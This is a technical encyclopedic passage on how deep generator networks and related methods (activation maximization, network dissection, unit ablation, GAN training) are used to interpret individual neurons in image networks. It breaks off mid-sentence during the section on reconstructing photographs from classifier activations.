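# Deep generator networks and what generated images reveal about individual neurons

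## What it means for a neuron in an image network to have learned something

A deep generator network is an artificial neural network that turns a short list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. Since 2016, researchers have used these networks to find out what single neurons do. Some use a generator to search for the picture that most excites a neuron in another network or in a living brain. Others study what each of the generator's own neurons adds to the picture. This work is part of interpretability research, which tries to explain in human terms how a trained network arrives at its output. It relies on a few ideas about what a neuron in an image network is.

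### Images, layers and units

A computer stores a colour photograph as a block of numbers. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, used images 227 pixels wide and 227 high. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so one image is 154,587 numbers. Their network closely copies the 2012 AlexNet design, which has 60 million adjustable weights. It is a classifier, a network that takes in an image and outputs a category, and it gives each image a score for each of 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

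Several layers lie between the image and the scores, and each computes new numbers from those of the previous layer. Each layer consists of units, also called neurons. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and, in most image networks, replaces a negative sum with zero. The result is the unit's activation. In a convolutional layer, a unit takes its inputs from a small patch of the previous layer and repeats the calculation with the same weights at every position. This produces a grid of activations called the unit's feature map. Many papers call such a unit a channel. The fifth layer of Yosinski's network has 256 units, each with a feature map of 13 by 13 values. A high value in the upper left corner of a map means that something in the upper left part of the image activates the unit strongly.

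A training program feeds the network labelled photographs, about 1.3 million of them in the case of ImageNet, measures how far the scores are from the correct label, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The labels give each output unit a meaning. One unit stands for "bell pepper" because training raises its score on photographs of bell peppers. Nobody assigns meanings such as "fur" or "wheel" to the hidden units, which lie in the layers between input and output. What a hidden unit comes to respond to is a by-product of reducing errors at the output, and it has to be found by experiment.

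A neuron sometimes learns to detect something that is not one of the training labels. Yosinski and his co-authors built a tool that displays every feature map live as the network processes webcam video, and found that unit 151 of the fifth layer responds to faces, including human faces, a cat's face and the faces of lions in a photograph. The version of ImageNet they used has no face category, though many of its photographs contain faces. Their explanation is that faces provide partial information that helps the network decide the category later.

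Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, measured a similar case. Their classifier had learned to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, including airfields, hangars and runways, without any label for airplanes. Its unit 150 nevertheless responded to airplanes. They tested that unit as an airplane detector on ImageNet images, which the network had never seen, and counted an image as an airplane if the highest value in the unit's feature map exceeded 23.4. This rule separated the two airplane categories from all the others with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Saying that the unit "has learned airplanes" is shorthand for a claim about which images raise its activation and which do not. Such a claim can be true to a degree, and here the rule misclassifies about one image in seven if both kinds of image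 count equally.

### Detecting and drawing

A generator runs in the opposite direction. The one that Bau and his co-authors studied takes 512 random numbers as its code and passes them through 15 convolutional layers to produce a picture of a kitchen, 256 pixels square. Its hidden units have activations and feature maps just as a classifier's do, and some of them also correspond to recognizable objects. Unit 381, for example, is active where lamp shades appear in the finished picture.

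Unit 381 in the generator helps draw lamp shades. It can't detect them, because it activates before there is an image. Bau and colleagues describe it as part of the computation that renders the object. In a classifier, the image comes first and causes the activation, so a unit can detect what is there. Researchers can therefore test a classifier unit by altering the image and measuring the unit's response, but to test a generator unit they change its activation and see what happens to the image.

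Researchers can study a unit in three ways. They can show the network photographs and note which ones raise the unit's activation. They can synthesize an image from scratch that raises the activation as far as possible. If the unit is in a generator, they can also observe what it contributes to the generated images.

Researchers were showing pictures to neurons long before deep learning. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel recorded from the visual cortex of a cat and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at a certain orientation. Machine-learning papers often cite a human example, the "Halle Berry neuron", which Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues reported in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005). They studied eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of the seizures. The patients saw around 90 pictures in a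 session, each shown six times for one second at a time. One cell in one patient's hippocampus fired at photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman (though not other Catwomen) and her written name. Of 993 recorded units, which included single cells and small clusters, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded to a particular person, building, animal or object across quite different views.

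The same paper warns against concluding that each such cell stands for one thing, and the warning also applies to artificial networks. Several cells responded to two different people. The researchers also had time to show only a tiny portion of all possible pictures, yet they found some that made these cells fire. That would be surprising if each cell had exactly one trigger. It is more likely that many of the cells have other triggers that the researchers never showed them.

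### Activation maximization on raw pixels

Photographs also make it hard to isolate what a unit responds to. If a unit responds to a picture of a lawn mower on grass, we can't tell from the picture alone whether the mower or the grass is responsible, as Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) note in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*. Unlike Hubel and Wiesel, researchers studying an artificial network know all the weights, so they can calculate how to change an image to make a unit respond more. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced this procedure in 2009 under the name activation maximization.

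Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, set it out as follows. Write $x$ for the image and $a(x)$ for the activation of the chosen unit when the network receives that image. (For a convolutional unit, $a(x)$ may be the value at one position or a summary of the whole feature map.) The weights stay frozen. The goal is the image with the highest activation:

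$$x^* = \arg\max_x a(x)$$

The search begins with an image $x_0$ of random noise. A forward pass through the network gives the unit's activation. A backward pass then gives the gradient, which consists of one derivative for each number in the image and tells how fast the activation would rise if that number went up a little. The program adds a small multiple of the gradient to the image and starts again:

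$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\,\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

Researchers choose the step size $\epsilon$ by trial and error, and they stop when the activation reaches a set level or after a fixed number of steps. The procedure finds a nearby peak of the activation, which may not be the highest one. Training uses the same method but changes the weights and keeps the images fixed.

The search finds images that activate the neuron very strongly, but those images can be unrecognizable to people. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues shows one produced for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a minor variant of AlexNet. The network classifies it as a bell pepper, but a person sees only fine-grained noise. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) started from the average ImageNet photograph plus a little noise and changed it until the network's confidence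 in the target category reached 99.99%, yet the results were still mostly unrecognizable.

The trouble must lie at least partly in the classifier, because it also appears in the 2014 paper's images from an evolutionary algorithm, which uses no gradient. The algorithm makes random changes and keeps the images that score best. In the more successful version, median confidence over the 1,000 categories reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, but a person who did not already know the category would not have named it from the image.

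Nguyen and colleagues favour the explanation that a classifier learns to tell categories apart but not what images in general look like. It divides the space of all possible images into regions, and every image falls into one of them, including the overwhelming majority that don't look like anything. The "bell pepper" region may be vastly larger than the part of it that photographs of peppers occupy. The classifier estimates $p(y|x)$, the probability of label $y$ given image $x$, but not $p(x)$, the probability of encountering image $x$ at all. A search that follows only the activation is therefore not guided towards the part of the region that contains photographs.

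The large number of pixel values makes this worse. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that networks behave almost linearly over small distances. Then if each of the 154,587 values moves by a tiny amount $\delta$ in the direction that raises the activation, the activation rises by roughly $\delta$ times the sum of the absolute values of the derivatives. Each change can be too small to see even when their combined effect on the activation is large. This is also why a search that starts from a real photograph of a school bus can end with an image that still looks like a school bus but that the network labels an ostrich. Researchers call such images adversarial examples.

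It is less clear why the noise is so fine-grained, with values that jump from one pixel to the next. Yosinski and colleagues tentatively suggest an explanation based on the first layer, whose units respond to edges and blobs of colour. On ordinary photographs, units for coarse edge patterns had an average activation of 90, while units for the finest patterns averaged only 5.4. For both to influence the next layer, the weights on the fine-pattern units may have to be larger. The backward pass multiplies by those same weights, which would strengthen fine patterns in the gradient. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, point instead to layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring values, which leave a fine grid-like pattern in the gradient, but they also acknowledge that they do not fully understand the effect. The noise persists in newer designs. Zhu and Cangelosi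 (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, still treat it as the main obstacle to a method meant to cover both convolutional networks and vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches.

An unrecognizable image is still a correct result, because the unit's activation really is that high. But it describes the unit's behaviour over all possible arrays of numbers, and most researchers want to know how the unit behaves on images a camera might have taken.

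### Hand-made priors

The remedy is to keep the search among images that look natural, and whatever does this job is called a prior. Before 2016 researchers wrote their priors by hand. They either subtracted a penalty $R(x)$ from the activation, so that the search maximized $a(x) - R(x)$, or applied some small correction to the image at each step. The main ones were these:

- Blur: smooth the image slightly every few steps, which wipes out fine noise before it can build up.
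- Total variation: penalize the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reports fairly good pictures from this penalty alone.
- Jitter: shift the image by a few pixels at random before each step, so that a pattern which works only at one exact position gains little.

Others shrank extreme pixel values or set unimportant pixels to zero. Someone must choose the strength of each remedy, and Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four that they liked. They write that a viewer can guess an output unit's category from the images made with these settings in nearly every case. They based this on their own impression, not a formal test, and they hand-picked many of the images they printed.

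Even the better pictures had a common defect. An image for "bell pepper" would contain several scattered pieces of pepper but no whole one. Researchers had seen similar repetition in the evolved images of the 2014 paper, and when they deleted some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell a little. They took this as a sign that classifiers learn local features and largely miss the overall shape of an object. But the search method could also have caused the repetition, because changing pixels one by one makes it easy to add another patch of green skin and hard to arrange a whole vegetable. Yosinski and his co-authors leaned towards this explanation after some of their beetle images showed coherent structure more than 100 pixels across, and they suggested that earlier priors had been too weak. In 2016 Nguyen and colleagues replaced the hand-made rules with a deep generator network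 and searched over its codes instead of pixels.

### Polysemantic units

Many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues show a unit that responds to two types of animal face and also to the bodies of cars. The face unit described earlier is not polysemantic, because human, cat and lion faces plainly have something in common. Classifying a unit this way is a matter of judgement, since the things it responds to might share a feature that nobody has noticed. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* discusses a similar cat-and-car unit and says that, as far as anyone can tell, no shared feature explains its responses.

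Polysemantic units cast doubt on studying neurons one at a time. Olah and his co-authors conclude that single neurons may not be the right elements for understanding a network, and that combinations of neurons may work better. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that Szegedy and colleagues had already found in 2013 that individual neurons in vision networks seemed no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons. However, some units, such as the airplane detector, work fairly well on their own.

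In practice, a method that reports only a unit's strongest response can also miss its other responses. Unit 2 of the fifth layer in Yosinski's network responds most strongly to dog faces, but it also responds to flowers, even though none of the nine training photographs that activate it most contains one. The researchers could see this in the live display when a flowered blanket came into view of the webcam, and partly in the images they had synthesized.

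## Probing neurons with real photographs

### The photographs that activate a unit most

Researchers found those nine photographs by running a large collection of images through the network, recording the unit's activation for each one, and keeping the nine with the highest activations. The procedure needs no gradient, so it works on any network whose activations can be read out.

*Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013) probed units with about 10 million regions cut from photographs. The program sorted the regions by how strongly they activated one unit, dropped those that largely overlapped a higher-scoring region, and displayed the highest-scoring regions that remained. The researchers showed these regions separately instead of averaging them so that they could see the different kinds of things that activate the unit.

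This variety is an advantage over a single synthesized image. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) points out that activation maximization gives no information about a unit's invariances, the ways an image can change while the unit still responds. A set of top photographs gives some idea of them. If it contains dogs of several breeds seen from several sides, the unit probably tolerates differences in breed and viewpoint. But a photograph usually contains many things, and we can't tell from the sorted list which of them the unit responds to.

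### Covering parts of the image

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, covered small pieces of photographs to find which parts affected a unit's activation. They studied an AlexNet network trained to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene. For each unit, they took the images with the highest activations from a set of 200,000. They made about 5,000 copies of every image, each with a different spot hidden behind a random patch 11 pixels square, moving the patch 3 pixels at a time. A spot was important if covering it changed the unit's activation a lot. Plotting the change for every position of the patch gave a map of the important areas.

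The researchers then centred each map on the point where the unit's activation had peaked, and averaged the maps over the top images. The average estimates the unit's receptive field, the area of the image that influences one value in the feature map. These areas were much smaller than the network's wiring allows. A unit in the last pooling layer (which keeps the highest values from the fifth convolutional layer) could draw on a square 195 pixels wide, but the measured width averaged 72 pixels.

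Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, then looked at the 60 image segments that most activated each unit. They described the common theme in their own words and marked the segments that did not fit it. For around 60% of the units in each layer, more than three quarters of the segments fitted the theme. Of the 256 units in the last pooling layer, 115 did not detect objects. Among the others, 15 detected buildings, 9 detected people and 6 detected lamps, with each lamp unit responding to a particular type of lamp.

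The network had never received a label for any of these objects. Zhou and his co-authors compared two possible reasons why it developed units for them anyway. The number of units for an object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object occurs in scene photographs, and at 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which it is the most useful clue. This fits Yosinski and colleagues' explanation of their face unit, that a network learns to detect things that help it choose between its categories.

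### Network dissection

Asking people about every unit is slow, and their free descriptions are hard to compare across networks. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the labelling. Its method, dissection, compares the regions where a unit is active with the outlines of known objects. At first the outlines came from images that people had labelled pixel by pixel. In 2020 the researchers replaced these hand-labelled images with a segmentation network, which labels the pixels of any image, including generated images.

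Bau and colleagues applied the 2020 version to VGG-16, the scene classifier with the airplane unit described earlier. It has 13 convolutional layers and learned from 1.8 million photographs. It picks the right one of 365 scene categories 53.3% of the time, where guessing would succeed 0.27% of the time. The last convolutional layer has 512 units, each with a feature map of 14 by 14 values. Dissection of one unit goes as follows:

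1. Run a set of photographs that played no part in training through the network, and enlarge each of the unit's feature maps to the size of the photograph by interpolating between its values.
2. Find the threshold $t_u$ that the unit's activation exceeds at only 1% of all positions in all the photographs. The positions above the threshold are the unit's active region.
3. Have the segmentation network mark the pixels that belong to each of 1,825 concepts. These are object classes, parts of objects, materials and colours.
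4. Measure the overlap between the active region and each concept, and label the unit with the concept that overlaps best.

The measure of overlap is intersection over union, or IoU. Write $a_u(x,p)$ for the activation of unit $u$ at position $p$ of image $x$, and let $s_c(x,p)$ be 1 where the segmentation network finds concept $c$ and 0 elsewhere. Then

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{P\left[s_c(x,p)=1 \ \text{and}\ a_u(x,p)>t_u\right]}{P\left[s_c(x,p)=1 \ \text{or}\ a_u(x,p)>t_u\right]}$$

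where $P$ is the share of all positions in all images that meet the condition. Suppose the active region covers 100 pixels, the concept covers 150, and they share 50. Together they cover 100 + 150 − 50 = 200 pixels, so the IoU is 50/200 = 0.25. Identical regions would score 1 and separate regions 0.

Bau and colleagues count a unit as matching a concept if the IoU is at least 0.04. High scores are difficult to reach because the active region always covers only 1% of positions. If a concept such as sky fills 20% of all pixels, even a unit that is active only on sky can't score above 0.01/0.20 = 0.05. A unit unrelated to the concept would score at most about 0.01, so a score of 0.04 is clearly better than chance, although most of the active region may still lie outside the concept. Every score also contains errors from the segmentation network, whose own average IoU against human outlines is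 only 23.4% for objects.

With this cut-off, the 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Several units often matched the same concept, such as "airplane" or "head". Two layers earlier, the units matched only 28 object classes but slightly more parts (25), so most of the object units appear at the end of the convolutional layers.

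Unit 150 matched "airplane" with an IoU of 0.09. Its 85.6% balanced accuracy on ImageNet is useful further evidence because ImageNet's photographs are of a different kind and were labeled by people.

People don't always accept the automatic labels from dissection. In 2017 Bau and colleagues showed raters the top image patches for units of an AlexNet scene classifier, using only units people had been able to interpret. For the last convolutional layer, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels other people had written. For the first layer, they accepted 82% of the human labels but only 37% of the automatic ones, because dissection's list of concepts had few suitable words for simple colours and textures.

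The 2017 paper also tested whether single units are easier to interpret than random mixtures of units, since Szegedy and colleagues had earlier found that the two seemed equally easy. The researchers replaced the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of the same units, chosen so that no information was lost and a suitably adjusted next layer would give exactly the same output. The mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units did. Single units in this layer are therefore easier to label than random combinations, although some other set of combinations might be easier still.

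### Removing units

A unit could be active on snow without the network using that activity. To find out what the units contribute, Bau and colleagues forced chosen units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 to output zero. Without retraining the network, they then measured how well it could still tell one kind of scene from all the others. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on this test.

For ski resorts, the four units whose individual removal did the most damage were labeled snow, mountain, house and tree. The researchers ranked the units on training photographs and measured the effect of removing them on new photographs, which reduces the risk of choosing units that looked important by luck.

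| Units left in the last convolutional layer | Accuracy for ski resorts (guessing: 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 categories (guessing: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| All except the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

After the researchers removed 20 of the network's 512 units, it could hardly recognize a ski resort but sorted scenes in general almost as well as before. When they kept only those 20, the network could still separate ski resorts from other scenes, though it lost nearly all its ability to sort scenes in general. The pattern was the same when they chose 20 units for each of the 365 categories. Removing a category's 20 units lowered accuracy for that category to 53.0% on average, while keeping only those units lowered it by an average of 3.6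 percentage points.

Units that were important to many categories tended to match concepts better, as measured by IoU, than units that were important to one category or none. When an adversarial attack imperceptibly changed a photograph of a ski resort so that the network classified it as a bedroom, activation fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees and rose in the units for beds, heads and sofas. Across 1,000 such attacks, the units whose activation changed most were those most important to the original category and the false one.

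These tests show convincingly that a few units matter to each category, but they are weaker evidence that the units matter because of the concepts in their labels. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), the philosopher Timo Freiesleben sets two conditions for a part of a network to represent a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present, and removing it must take away the concept's role in the prediction. Freiesleben concludes that individual units often meet the first condition only weakly and do not meet the second. Removing the "snow" unit lowers accuracy on ski resorts, but showing that this removes the role of snow would also require checking that the network no longer treats snowy and snowless slopes differently.

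### How well the units detect objects

A unit's top photographs are not enough to establish that it is an "object detector". In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) recorded AlexNet's hidden units on the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly, about 720 per category. A unit could look like a perfect lamp detector because its top 60 photographs all show lamps, even if it responds no more to the other 92% or so of the lamps than to anything else.

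Gale and colleagues found that the most selective units missed many photographs of their category, responded to many photographs of other categories, or did both. They found the same faults in some units that dissection had labelled as object detectors in VGG-16 and another network, GoogLeNet. They concluded that networks of this kind do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

This is compatible with 85.6% accuracy for airplanes because balanced accuracy gives airplanes and non-airplanes equal weight, and airplanes are rare. Suppose unit 150 responds above the threshold to 85.6% of airplane photographs and 14.4% of all others, one combination that gives the published figure. Only 2 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are airplanes. In a set of 1,000 photographs, one from each category, an average of 1.7 of the 2 airplane photographs and about 144 of the others would exceed the threshold.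 Only about one in 85 of the photographs above the threshold would show an airplane.

Both papers' measurements can therefore be correct. Unit 150 responds much more strongly to airplanes than to most other things, but it would still be a poor airplane detector on its own. It doesn't need to be a good one, because later layers combine hundreds of units, and the others can outweigh a false alarm in one.

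### Labels in 2025 and 2026

Dissection can only label a unit with a concept from its list. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025), the user writes the list, and a segmentation model that accepts arbitrary words outlines each concept. Labels can also be logical formulas such as "(Cat AND White) OR Dog", which suit polysemantic units. The method splits each unit's activations into five ranges and finds a formula for each. In a test on 512 units of a scene classifier, the average IoU for the highest range was 0.079, compared with 0.070 when people drew the outlines. There are too many formulas to try them all, and the usual search can miss the best one. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) gives a search that always finds it.

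Instead of outlines, other methods use models such as CLIP, which represents images and text in a common space, so that a program can score how well a phrase fits a picture. CLIP-Dissect compares a unit's activations with these scores. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) introduced SemanticLens in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. It places the units themselves in the common space and can search for units tied to misleading features of the training data. Still other methods give the top photographs to a language model or a captioning model, which writes a description. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) also gives the model contrasting examples.

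How well a label seems to fit a unit depends on which photographs are used to test it. Most human tests of labelling methods have checked only whether a label fits the photographs that activate the unit most. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead estimated the correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of the labelled concept over the whole ImageNet validation set. Labels for rare concepts are hard to test this way, because a random sample of photographs may not contain the concept. The researchers therefore showed raters more of the photographs that were likely to affect the result, then corrected for the uneven sampling. They estimate that this and a better way of combining the ratings cut the cost of the study from $108,000 to $720.

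Oikarinen and colleagues compared five methods of explaining units on 200 units, half from a convolutional network and half from a vision transformer. Linear Explanations did best, with an average correlation of 0.19. CLIP-Dissect came second with 0.16, and two methods based on large language models scored about 0.12. Linear Explanations chose from a fixed list of concepts, so its advantage did not come from a larger vocabulary. The researchers think it did best because it was the only one of the five designed to explain a unit's whole range of activations, whereas the language models wrote descriptions that were too specific to the photographs that activated the unit most. Even 0.19 is low. Rater errors probably account for part of this, but a short label evidently leaves out most of what determines a unit's activation.

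The researchers left the original dissection method out of the human study after it scored 0.12 on the convolutional network in an automated comparison, about half the score of Linear Explanations. Its concept list lacks the animal species that many ImageNet units respond to, and the researchers acknowledge that the method might do better on a scene classifier.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses generated images as well as photographs. It starts with ImageNet category names, some chosen because their photographs strongly activate the unit. A language model takes the names and their scores and proposes a new concept. An image generator makes five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a broader concept that covers the best three. For one unit, the label changed from "pool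 table" to "weightlifting", which activated the unit more.

In every network tested, LINE separated images of the labelled concept from other images better than three earlier methods. However, this benchmark uses generated images, so it may favour LINE, which also uses them to choose its labels. Zaigrajew and colleagues also measured the correlation between activations and how well each image fitted the label. On that measure, an earlier method that describes the photographs that activate a neuron most beat LINE on both networks trained on scenes.

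### What photographs can't settle

Nguyen and colleagues give three reasons for synthesizing images instead of collecting them. One is that collected images should resemble those the network was trained on, but researchers may not have the training images or even know what they were. This is still a problem with networks such as DINOv3, one of those in the LINE study, because its training dataset is not public.

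Even a very large collection of photographs may not contain the most informative image for a unit. There are vastly more possible images than photographs, and a unit may respond most to a combination of features that nobody has photographed. The sorted list doesn't show whether this is the case, because some photographs always rank first, even if their activations fall far short of the highest the unit can reach.

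A remaining difficulty is that some things tend to appear together, such as lawn mowers and grass. Covering the grass could test whether a unit responds to it, but a patch 11 pixels square hides only a little of a lawn. If either the mower or the grass is enough to activate the unit, covering only one may not change the activation. Dissection can show that the active region lies on the mower rather than the grass, but each value in the feature map depends on a wider area of the image, so the unit may still need grass nearby. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a synthesized image is more informative here. Their image for the "lawn mower" output contains grass, although the search aimed only to raise that unit's activation. This suggests that the unit responds to grass as well as mowers, unless the grass comes from the generator itself.

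## How a generator network turns a code into a picture

Whether the grass could come from the generator depends on how it makes pictures and what it learned during training. In *Learning to Generate Chairs, Tables and Cars with Convolutional Networks* (2014), a network learned to draw chairs from a short code that gave the number of a 3D model (which fixed the style), a viewpoint, and optional settings such as colour and brightness. People chose what each part of that code meant, but in the generators used in neuron studies, the effect of each number in the code is a by-product of training.

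### Upconvolution

A classifier's feature maps usually shrink from layer to layer, so a generator needs an operation that enlarges them. The usual one is upconvolution, which enlarges a map and then applies an ordinary convolution. In *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016) double the width and height of a map by inserting zeros between its values, and the convolution then fills in those gaps.

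For example, spacing out the row 1, 3 with zeros gives 1, 0, 3, 0. A convolution with weights ½, 1, ½ then adds half of each neighbour to every value. If anything beyond the edge counts as zero, the result is 1, 2, 3, 1.5, and the gap between 1 and 3 is filled with their average. Training sets the real weights, and with other weights the same operation can produce a sharp edge or a texture.

Many papers call this operation transposed convolution or deconvolution. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) advises against "deconvolution" because in mathematics that word means the inverse of a convolution, and a transposed convolution is not the inverse.

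The zeros can produce a visible pattern in the picture. If the row is 1, 1, 1 and all three weights are 1, the enlarged row alternates between 1 and 2 (apart from the edge), although the original was flat. In two dimensions this gives a checkerboard. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* reports such patterns in pictures from a large share of the generators of its time, most visibly where colours are strong. Training can find weights that cancel the pattern, but doesn't always.

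### The layers of a Progressive GAN

The kitchen generator in Bau and colleagues' study is a Progressive GAN, a design that Karras, Aila and colleagues introduced in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017). GAN stands for generative adversarial network, which refers to how the generator is trained. This design enlarges a map by copying each value into a 2-by-2 block, so there are no zeros to fill.

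The code consists of 512 numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution. The first layer has 512 units, and each produces a feature map of 4 by 4 values. Each of these 8,192 values is a weighted sum of all 512 numbers in the code, with its own set of weights, so any number in the code can affect any part of the picture. The second layer is an ordinary convolution, where each unit takes its inputs from patches of 3 by 3 positions across all 512 maps. The network then doubles the width and height of the maps to 8 by 8, applies two more convolutions, and repeats these steps up to a size of 256 by 256.

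| Convolutional layers | Size of each feature map | Units in each layer | Activations in each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4 × 4 | 512 | 8,192 |
| 3 and 4 | 8 × 8 | 512 | 32,768 |
| 5 and 6 | 16 × 16 | 512 | 131,072 |
| 7 and 8 | 32 × 32 | 512 | 524,288 |
| 9 and 10 | 64 × 64 | 256 | 1,048,576 |
| 11 and 12 | 128 × 128 | 128 | 2,097,152 |
| 13 and 14 | 256 × 256 | 64 | 4,194,304 |
| 15 | 256 × 256 | 3 | 196,608 |

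The three maps of the last layer are the red, green and blue values of the picture. Each colour value is a weighted sum of the 64 activations at the same pixel.

One position in a 4 by 4 map corresponds to a square 64 pixels wide in the finished picture, while one position in a 64 by 64 map corresponds to a square 4 pixels wide. The early layers can therefore determine where large things appear, while the late layers can affect only detail. Most of the network's capacity is in the early layers, since the first eight contain about 90% of its roughly 23 million weights.

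A unit multiplies a negative sum by 0.2 instead of replacing it with zero, so its activation can be negative. After each 3 by 3 convolution, the network divides all the activations at a position by their root mean square. This stops the values from growing out of control during training, but it also makes a unit's activation at a position depend partly on the activations of all the other units in the layer at that position.

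The word "progressive" refers to the order of training. Karras and colleagues began with a generator that could only make pictures of 4 by 4 pixels. After training with 800,000 photographs shrunk to the same size, they added the pair of layers for 8 by 8 pixels. They gradually mixed in the new layers' output over the next 800,000 photographs, trained for 800,000 more, and then added the next pair. The network thus learned large-scale structure before fine detail. They report that this method often reached comparable quality two to six times faster than training all the layers from the beginning.

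### Adversarial training

Nobody knows how to write a formula that measures how closely a picture resembles a photograph of a kitchen. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained a second network, the discriminator $D$, to provide the measure. It takes an image and estimates the probability that the image is a real training photograph rather than the generator's output. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) compares the method to a two-sample test in statistics, which checks whether two sets of data could have come from the same source.

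Write $z$ for a code and $G(z)$ for the picture that the generator makes from it. Both networks train on one objective:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\left(1 - D(G(z))\right)\right]$$

The first term is an average over training photographs $x$ and the second an average over random codes. If the discriminator gives every photograph 0.9 and every generated picture 0.1, the total is 2 log 0.9, or about −0.21. If it can't tell them apart and gives everything 0.5, the total is 2 log 0.5, or about −1.39. Training the discriminator raises the total and training the generator lowers it. The two alternate:

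1. Generate a batch of pictures from random codes, take an equal number of photographs, and adjust the discriminator's weights so that it separates the two better.
2. Generate another batch and run it through the discriminator. A backward pass through the discriminator gives the direction in which each pixel should change for the picture to pass as real, and it continues into the generator to show how each weight should change. Adjust only the generator's weights.

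The generator learns about kitchens only through the discriminator's gradient. It never receives a photograph, and training uses no labels such as "lamp shade". After training, researchers discard the discriminator.

The objective needs a small change in practice. Early in training, the generated pictures are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. If it gives one of them a score of 0.01, a slight increase in that score changes $\log(1 - D)$ at a rate of only about 1, but $\log D$ at a rate of 100. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained the generator to raise $\log D(G(z))$, which has the same aim but gives a much stronger gradient at the start.

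They also proved that if the networks could represent any function and the discriminator were always the best possible, the total would reach its lowest value, −log 4, only when generated pictures had exactly the same distribution as the photographs. Real networks do not meet these conditions. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that with neural networks the usual conditions for reaching the global solution fail, and that practical training methods are not exact solvers. One known failure is that the generator maps many different codes to the same picture. Karras and colleagues point out that the objective does not explicitly require the generator to cover everything in the training data, so a kitchen generator may omit objects that real kitchens contain.

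Another version of the objective drops the probability between 0 and 1 and uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. This version is more stable than the original objective, whose gradient can point in almost random directions when photographs and generated pictures are very easy to tell apart.

A trained GAN provides some of the information a classifier lacks about which images are probable. It can produce images that are probable, at least by the standard of its training photographs, although it doesn't calculate how probable an image is.

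### Rebuilding a photograph from a classifier's activations

Dosovitskiy and Brox wanted to know how much information about a photograph remains in the deep layers of a classifier, so they trained generator networks, each of which reconstructs the photograph from the activations in one layer. Nguyen and colleagues later reused these generators for their searches.

Training uses four networks. The encoder $E$ is an AlexNet classifier cut off at some layer, with its weights frozen. If the cut comes after the sixth layer, fc6, the encoder turns the 154,587 numbers of a photograph into a code of 4,096 activations. Layer fc6 is fully connected, so each unit takes input from the whole previous layer and has a single activation instead of a feature map. The generator $G$ passes the code through three fully connected layers and arranges the result as 256 maps of 4 by 4 values. Six upconvolutions,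 with three ordinary convolutions in between, then enlarge these maps into a colour picture 256 pixels square. A comparator $C$ and a discriminator $D$ help measure how good the picture is.

Measuring error only by the pixel-by-pixel difference between the generated picture and the original photograph produces blur. The code does not record the exact position of every blade of grass, so the guess with the smallest expected squared error is an average over all the likely positions. Dosovitskiy and Brox give the example of a pattern of black and white stripes shifted by one stripe. The shifted copy looks far more like the original than plain grey does, but it is wrong at every pixel by the full difference between black and white, while grey is wrong by only half of that.

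They therefore added two other losses. For a photograph $x$ with code $z = E(x)$, training lowers

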